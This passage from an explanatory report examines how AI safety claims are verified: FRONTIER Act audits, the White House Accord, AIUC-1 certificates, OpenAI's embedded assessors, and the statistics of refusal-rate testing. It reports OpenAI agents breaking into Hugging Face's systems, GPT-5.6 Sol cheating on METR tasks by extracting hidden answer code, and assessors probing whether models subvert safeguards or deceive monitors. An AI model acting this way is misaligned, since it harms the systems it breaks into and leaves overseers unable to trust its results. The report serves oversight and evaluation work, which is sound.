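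The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The report would also describe the methods used, and the lead auditor would sign it. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

### The IVO's assessment

An IVO would examine whether the framework itself is good enough. It would also examine the developer's governance and how the developer monitors and responds to risks. The assessment would include risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

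To obtain a licence, an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and measures, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence for reasons including obsolete methods. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one able to take on the work.

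The IVO would have the right to see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems. The developer could impose security rules, but the House bill requires these to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially restricted access, the IVO's report would have to say so. A buyer reading the published version could then give less weight to a favourable conclusion.

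The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would identify weaknesses and recommend corrections. A senior official of the IVO would sign it, certifying that it was accurate, omitted nothing material and came from qualified people without conflicts of interest. The IVO would send it to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This would prevent the developer from withholding the final version from the government, and perhaps from negotiating over a draft that the government never saw.

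Suppose the report arrives on 1 March and says that the model refuses 99.9% of single requests but stops refusing during long conversations. It recommends more testing and another filter. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. It might agree to add the filter but decline to extend the tests. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy. The next full report is due by the start of September, or earlier if the IVO thinks the risks require it. New information that overturned a previous finding would also require a supplementary report.

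The developer could remove trade secrets, personal information, and details that would endanger security or public safety from the published copy. It would have to say what kind of material it had removed and why. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad. Journalists and buyers would have no such right under the bill, and could not obtain the government's copy through a freedom of information request.

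The bill imposes no general duty on developers to carry out the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In the example, the developer could keep selling the model without extending its tests, as long as it responded on time, the risk was not imminent, and no regulation required the extra testing. Publishing the IVO's opinion might embarrass the developer into changing its mind, but that would depend on whether customers read the opinion and cared about it.

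### Compliance and adequacy

Whether a developer follows its framework is a separate question from whether the framework is good. Suppose the framework requires the developer to test its model every month and withdraw it if it refuses fewer than 99.9% of dangerous requests. The compliance auditor would look for twelve sets of results, check the scores and find out who approved any exceptions. If the developer forgot the August test, the auditor should report a departure from the framework, even if the model behaved well throughout.

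The IVO would have to ask whether a 99.9% refusal rate is enough, which depends on information that the twelve test results don't contain. At that rate, the model will answer 1,000 dangerous requests a year if people send it a million, and ten if they send ten thousand. The danger also depends on who is asking, how much the answers add to what those people could find elsewhere, and how much harm they could do with the answers.

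Relying on compliance audits alone would reward vague promises. A developer that promises monthly tests with a fixed threshold can fail in ways an auditor can easily detect, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can defend almost anything it does. The federal minimum requirements might prevent the worst cases, and the adequacy assessment should expose weak frameworks at very large developers. Other large developers would face only the compliance audit.

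Adequacy is much harder to establish. Under the House bill, a developer's safeguards must be strong enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An assessor might start by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 gives ten expected deaths a year, while 1 in 100,000 gives one every ten years. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and neither could readily prove the other wrong.

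They would also have to value the benefits. A model that speeds up drug research might justify more risk than one that writes advertisements, but the bill does not specify how to compare the two. It also does not distinguish benefits to the developer's customers from risks to people who never use the model. These are political judgements as much as technical ones, and the regulatory-markets proposal was designed to leave them to government. The bill gives government an important part in them, since the Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods and set minimum requirements for assessments. If those requirements were loose, however, two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model because they valued its benefits differently.

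Fathom regards competing methods as a strength, because verifiers can improve them without waiting for Congress. The technology industry is more worried about the lack of a common measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at a Washington panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. His objection applies more to the adequacy assessment than to the compliance audit, which already has a standard in the developer's framework, even if a weak one.

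### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from early September, shows that the bill had gone to two House committees and that neither had acted on it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

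Trahan was meanwhile rewriting it. The new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

The largest change concerns state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. The Illinois audit duty would clearly be at risk. SB 813 might survive largely intact because it places duties on IVOs and a state agency, not on developers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticised this restriction on the states and the lack of any route for whistleblowers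 to report violations.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. Under this version, Illinois could probably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. Developers might then face separate audits under Illinois and federal law, the kind of duplication the industry wants Congress to prevent.

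Congress looked unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. At the Washington panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia was not confident that it could do so within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect it to. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw interest from both parties in rules for frontier models but thought divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

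### Would compulsory verification become licensing?

Opponents of licensing worry that it would let officials decide which AI models people may build and would favour established companies. Compulsory verification could indirectly lead to the same result, because government would choose the verifiers and approve their methods, and a developer might feel unable to release a model that its verifier considered unsafe. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to file a statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before building or operating frontier models.

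The bill's text counters much of this objection. The filing identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a complete filing because a model seems dangerous. The bill licenses only IVOs. A developer may release a new model before the IVO reports on it if it publishes its own account of the model and its risk assessments by the time of release. An unfavourable report does not automatically take the model off the market.

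Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict a model only by issuing an emergency order on the ground that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing on the provisional order and challenge a final one in court. This power is considerable but limited to emergencies, and a developer would not need permission in ordinary circumstances.

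A rival bill comes much closer to licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. They could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary access for government testers and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

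Verification also seems less likely to protect established companies here than it would under a universal licence. New companies would not need a compliance audit until they had spent $1 billion on AI, and the most demanding assessment would apply to businesses with billions of dollars in revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to publish information about it, but would not have to hire an IVO.

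If the Under Secretary's regulations required developers to obtain a favourable IVO opinion before release, IVOs would in effect become licensing authorities. A shortage of IVOs could have a similar effect, because a developer that disagreed with its verifier might be unable to find another. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

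## What do voluntary certificates and agreements attest?

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and Congress may never require them. For now, an American developer that wants outside support for its safety claims mostly has to arrange it itself. It can pay an auditor to certify how it manages AI or how one of its products behaves, make a public commitment such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or let outside researchers study its models from the inside. As of early December 2026, none of these arrangements would establish that a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests.

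### Certifying the company or the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. A certificate under it covers the organization's management system, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. If a developer replaced its model the day after the audit, the certificate would still be accurate as long as staff followed the same procedures. That may suit a customer who expects the model to change.

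AIUC-1 instead certifies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or writing software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm that audits against both standards, describes a two-part examination. An independent auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it misbehave. Sensiba was advertising its services, so its praise for AIUC-1 is weak evidence, but the procedure it describes at least examines the product itself.

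The code and configuration should show which tools the agent can use and which filters are on. The logs record what the agent has done for real customers, few of whom were trying to break it. Adversarial prompts show what happens when someone does try, but only for the attacks the testers thought of.

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to one agent as its owner has set it up. Many companies build agents on a frontier developer's model, and the same model may behave differently with another company's instructions and filters. So a frontier developer could not truthfully advertise a customer's certificate as evidence that the underlying model is safe.

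Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then had to carry out a "witness audit", in which AIUC scrutinised its work on Cresta, a customer-service company. This is a sensible way to check that an auditor is competent. But AIUC also launched the standard and runs the technical tests, as well as deciding who may audit. Other industries usually give these jobs to separate bodies, so that a weak standard or a lenient test is more likely to be noticed.

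"Underwriting" in AIUC's name refers to insurance, where an underwriter decides which risks to cover and at what price. Insurance could give a certifier a good reason to be strict, because a company that had to pay out when a certified agent failed would lose money by certifying bad agents. A company that only collected audit fees might profit from certifying them. The incentive to be strict exists only if whoever sets the tests also bears a substantial part of the losses, and only for the kinds of loss the policy covers.

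In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, and includes quarterly retesting of the agent. The combination resembles the joint certificates for management systems and products that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group wanted. Quarterly tests are frequent compared with most certification, but an agent that changed the day after a test could run for almost three months before the next one.

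### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

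The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

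The outside assessor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Like the compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act, the assessor need not ask whether the controls are good enough. A filter designed to stop 95% of requests for help with chemical weapons would pass if it stopped 95%. An assessor could still question that target, but the company would not have to hire one who would.

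Desai's main criticism is that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to examine only a few controls, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent review of their work.

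Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would probably bring it business. But Desai is right about the text, which refers only to "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. It is harder to decide whom a definition should include. Accounting firms know how to examine controls and records, while AI research groups know more about how models misbehave, and a rule based on how either profession works could exclude people who are needed. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

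The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. On 3 December their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House then announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

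An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so one might require a refusal rate of at least 99.9% and another 95%, and both could meet the deadline. The dates do make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping their word, since by January anyone can ask each one to name its auditor. A company that had not hired one would be breaking a promise to the White House, but the Accord alone would not make that illegal.

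### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the most detailed arrangement of this kind. It had signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as "embedded assessors", studying its models and safety work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. The agreements came at about the time California sued OpenAI over its safety record.

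Most of the work concerns alignment, which here means whether a model does what its developers intend. The terms differ considerably between the four.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
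| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
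| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour by analysing the inside of the model | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt.

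METR will study a run of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

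According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI studying how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", where a model earns its reward without properly doing the task. The review could reveal that the tests miss certain kinds of deception. A favourable review would show that the tests are sound, but not that the model passes them. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, on how test results affect decisions to release models.

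Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI debug its training. Thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but someone who helps correct a model is poorly placed to judge it independently.

### How much access is enough?

Critics object mainly that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics raise similar points. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't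 be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who wanted to know why a test was cancelled could search for the discussion or ask a colleague in another team, but an assessor may not know that the test existed.

Apollo's terms limit both whom it can talk to and what it can publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. If the engineer is not on the approved list and approached Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still cannot publish what it heard unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but might not know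 that it concerned a week without monitoring.

OpenAI has accepted some restraints in return. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would struggle to check the reason given, because it cannot inspect material it has not received. Apollo's right to describe the gaps is therefore valuable. Readers are much less likely to mistake a report for unqualified approval if it lists what the assessors could not examine.

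OpenAI says it is providing "deep access" to sensitive tools and models, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots go well beyond the access outsiders had in the Hugging Face investigation, when three researchers spent six days on site, but they fall clearly short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the pilots as a retreat from that promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

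### Why this is assessment and not certification

Certification needs a specified requirement. OpenAI's assessors have questions to investigate but no published standard to apply, and OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Nobody has defined what result would count as a pass, so there is no certificate that OpenAI could advertise or that anyone could withdraw if the models got worse.

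A certifier who runs a fixed test can miss any failure that the standard does not cover, whereas METR can follow up anything that looks odd in the training run. For behaviour that researchers are only beginning to understand, an open investigation may well be more informative than a certificate based on a premature standard. But it is less useful to a hospital comparing two models, because the assessors are not asking OpenAI's competitors the same questions.

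The four assessments also leave out much of what a certifier would want to know. Thezvi observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is for. They focus on models during training and internal use, so they would not test a claim about how often a model refuses dangerous requests from the public.

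Apollo's task comes closest to verifying a claim. To certify that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", OpenAI and Apollo would need to specify the models, the dates and what counts as an attempt. Certification would also be difficult because a single overlooked attempt would make the claim false. Apollo will see selected models over agreed periods. If it finds nothing, it can report that it found no attempts in the records it examined, which is a weaker claim than the original.

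## What evidence can prove a safety or capability claim?

OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion would be hard to prove. It is easier to prove that a model can do something, since one good demonstration can be enough, or to support a claim about its refusal rate with a few thousand well-chosen tests. But test results alone are not enough to show that a model cannot do something or that its risks are acceptable.

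### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | "It finds unknown flaws in software" | A success that others can reproduce | Evidence that the model cheated or had seen the answer |
| The model cannot do something | "It cannot help a novice make a virus" | Failure despite skilled and varied attempts | One reproducible success |
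| A safeguard works | "It refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests" | A large random sample of requests, and attacks by experts | More failures than the claim allows |
| The company follows a practice | "We test every version before release" | Records, system logs and interviews that agree | One untested release |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | "It is safe enough to release" | An argument that combines other evidence, and an agreed limit on risk | A broken step in the argument, or a stricter limit |

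Vishwarupe and colleagues sort published safety claims by subject, and their five types fit into three of these rows. "Harmlessness evaluations" report how often a model refuses harmful requests. "Controllability" claims report how often it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. "Alignment reduction" claims compare a model before and after training, for example that training cut toxic answers by 80%. All three are claims that a safeguard works, although the last also requires access to the earlier version of the model. A "red-team summary" reports what testers found when they played the attacker. If they got no significant help with weapons, the developer will usually want to claim that the model cannot provide it. A "risk-card summary", such as "low risk to critical infrastructure", is a claim about acceptable risk.

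The paper also separates descriptive claims from normative ones. "The model refused 94% of these prompts" is descriptive. It becomes part of a normative claim when the developer uses it to argue that the model is ready for release or that its safeguards are adequate. Vishwarupe and colleagues want stronger evidence for normative claims. Under their proposal for conference papers, researchers would publish their test materials where this is safe and otherwise show them to a confidential panel. Researchers who could do neither would have to weaken the claim. Certifiers could sensibly adopt the same rule. A developer that refused to show anyone its tests on nerve agents could still say it had run them, but could not use them to prove that its model was below a danger threshold.

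### Why one success outweighs many failures

Suppose a model finds a serious, previously unknown flaw in a program. If other testers can reproduce the result, and the model did not have the answer in advance, then the model can find such flaws. A thousand failures on other programs would show that it is unreliable, which matters to a customer who wants to use it every day, but they would not disprove the capability.

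A model's failure to show an ability is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely a result would be under each explanation. If a model has a dangerous ability but shows it only once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts will find nothing 99.5% of the time. The figure is 100% if the model lacks the ability, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two cases apart.

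A reproduced success is much more informative. If testers would wrongly credit an incapable model one time in a hundred, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100 under Kaur's formula, assuming a capable model would certainly have succeeded. If a capable model had only a one in five chance of succeeding, the odds would still rise twentyfold.

No number of failed attempts can prove an unqualified claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task. Testers can make the claim more plausible by showing that the model still fails with better tools and more time, or that it also fails at easier steps on which the task depends. They can also narrow the claim to one that evidence can establish, such as "Specialists failed to get a working exploit from this version in three weeks."

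### Elicitation and the test harness

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. Much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps between them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

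The gap was even larger for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one using OpenAI's own memory features. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the first.

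Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct, but they come from different harnesses. ARC Prize uses the standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, to compare models on equal terms. It uses the other to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%.

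A certifier should choose the harness to suit the claim. It should test Astra and Sol in the same harness to certify that Astra outperforms Sol. To certify that a model cannot do something dangerous, it should use whichever harness gets the most out of the model, because attackers will look for that harness too. Developers' incentives make this harder. OpenAI investigated a low score that made its model look weak, but a developer whose model scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge has far less reason to find out whether a different setting would triple the score.

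Even with a fixed harness, testers must decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", meaning the length of software task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three results:

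| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures. A developer that advertised "270 hours" without mentioning the cheating would be citing a number that METR had calculated but did not consider robust.

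### How many tests would support the 99.9% claim?

Suppose the developer and the certifier have agreed on the model version, the class of dangerous requests and the test conditions. The certifier draws requests at random from that class, and the model refuses every one. How many requests does the certifier need to test?

If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

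p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

If a system passes every test, it takes 2,995 tests to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. None of the eight public test collections that Kaur examined is that large. Passing all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection, would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.57%, or one in 174, at the same confidence level.

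The 95% confidence level means that a model that fails more than once in a thousand requests has less than a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. Passing doesn't make the developer's claim 95% likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. The calculation also assumes that the developer did not run the test several times and submit the best result.

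Someone deciding whether to allow a release might want stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks a model is equally likely to fail at a worrying rate or at half that rate, and that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a clean result strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

| Claimed refusal rate | Clean tests for a 95% upper bound | Clean tests to shift the odds 100-fold |
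|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 915 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Showing through testing that a system fails one-tenth as often takes ten times as many runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary programs, it proposes proving mathematically that most of the program is correct and testing only the rest. Nobody can yet do this for an AI system's refusals, because the proof would require a formal definition of a dangerous answer.

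Requiring a perfect score can also reject models that are better than claimed. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the claimed failure rate, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of passing them all, it would need a true failure rate of at most about one in 58,000. The certifier can instead allow a few failures and run more tests. It would need about 4,740 tests to allow one failure, and about 6,300 to allow two.

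Someone also has to judge the answers. A chemist spending two minutes on each of 2,995 answers would need about 100 hours, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. If the judge misses one dangerous answer in five, 2,995 tests with no dangerous answers detected are too few to support the claim, and the certifier needs about 3,740. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring researchers to report such error rates with the result.

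The same arithmetic applies to a company's practices. An auditor who picks 59 release decisions at random from a large number and finds that staff followed the rules in all of them can be 95% confident that they did so in at least 95% of all the decisions. But this covers only the decisions the company recorded.

### When the tests are not independent

The figure of 2,995 holds only if each test is a fresh random draw. Test writers rarely work that way. They often reword one dangerous question many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In the extreme case, 2,995 prompts that reword just 30 questions provide only 30 independent tests, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

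Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 2,995 tests then provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones, and the certifier would need about 10,200 tests to support the claim.

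Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, collected five responses to each, and flagged four prompts for harmful responses. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each flagged prompt produced one harmful response out of five, the rate per response would be a fifth of the rate per prompt. A certificate should state the rate per response, because users receive responses.

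### Requests from people who want an answer

A random sample represents the people who will use the model only if the certifier samples from the right population. A model that refuses every dangerous request in English but none in Welsh could pass any number of English tests and still answer every dangerous request from a Welsh speaker. Kaur compared two popular test collections with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. As Kaur acknowledges, the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. They might resemble them quite closely, but there is no large public record of real attacks to compare them with.

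At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A skilled attacker could do better by choosing requests and adapting them after each refusal. A model could therefore refuse 99.9% of random dangerous requests and still offer little protection against a determined person, unless the developer also detected and blocked repeated attempts.

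Expert attacks therefore need to be part of the evidence, but testers cannot count each attempt as a separate trial, as they can with random prompts. If an expert spends a week on 100 attempts, each building on the one before, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a different expert starting from scratch. Counting the attempts separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

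A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts if it breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the question is whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to reduce the odds of the higher rate by the same factor. But if the team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure to break the new one reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur invented these rates as illustrations. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, testers would have to try their methods on a model known to have the weakness or dangerous ability, and few developers report having done so.

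Researchers can apply the counting method to long exchanges by treating each whole conversation as one test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes work that draws conversations at random from a model of how people move between questions and estimates how often a conversation ends in a catastrophic answer. The estimate holds only for attackers who behave as that model assumes, so it doesn't cover someone who invents a new approach.

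### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A refusal rate counts all failures equally, but developers also want to know whether they have found the important ways their system can fail. They can add a safeguard once they know that a coding agent sometimes deletes a database, but not for a fault that has never appeared.

The Good-Turing method can estimate the chance that the next test of an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure. Biologists use it to estimate what share of animals belong to species they have not yet recorded. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a developer runs 5,000 tests and five kinds of failure appear only once, the estimated chance is about 5 in 5,000, or 0.1%.

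In practice, testers look at results as they go. *CORE-RL* (2026), on software that learns by trial and error, recommends adding tests only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but ordinary statistical bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. With these bounds, a tester who checks after every run and stops when the results look favourable will declare success too often.

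Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way around this. Their method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still above a chosen limit. The bettor gains a little when a test finds nothing new and loses when it reveals a new failure. The tester can stop once the winnings are large enough. The guarantee holds whenever the tester stops, because the calculation accounts for repeated checking. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

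A certifier could use this method to support the claim that the chance of the next session revealing a new kind of failure is below 0.1%, but not the claim that testing has found every kind of failure. A rare failure that testing missed might be the worst one. The basic method also assumes that the test sessions are independent draws from the sessions users will have after release. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where testers sample differently, but an attacker's future requests are much harder to sample.

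### A trial with novices in a laboratory

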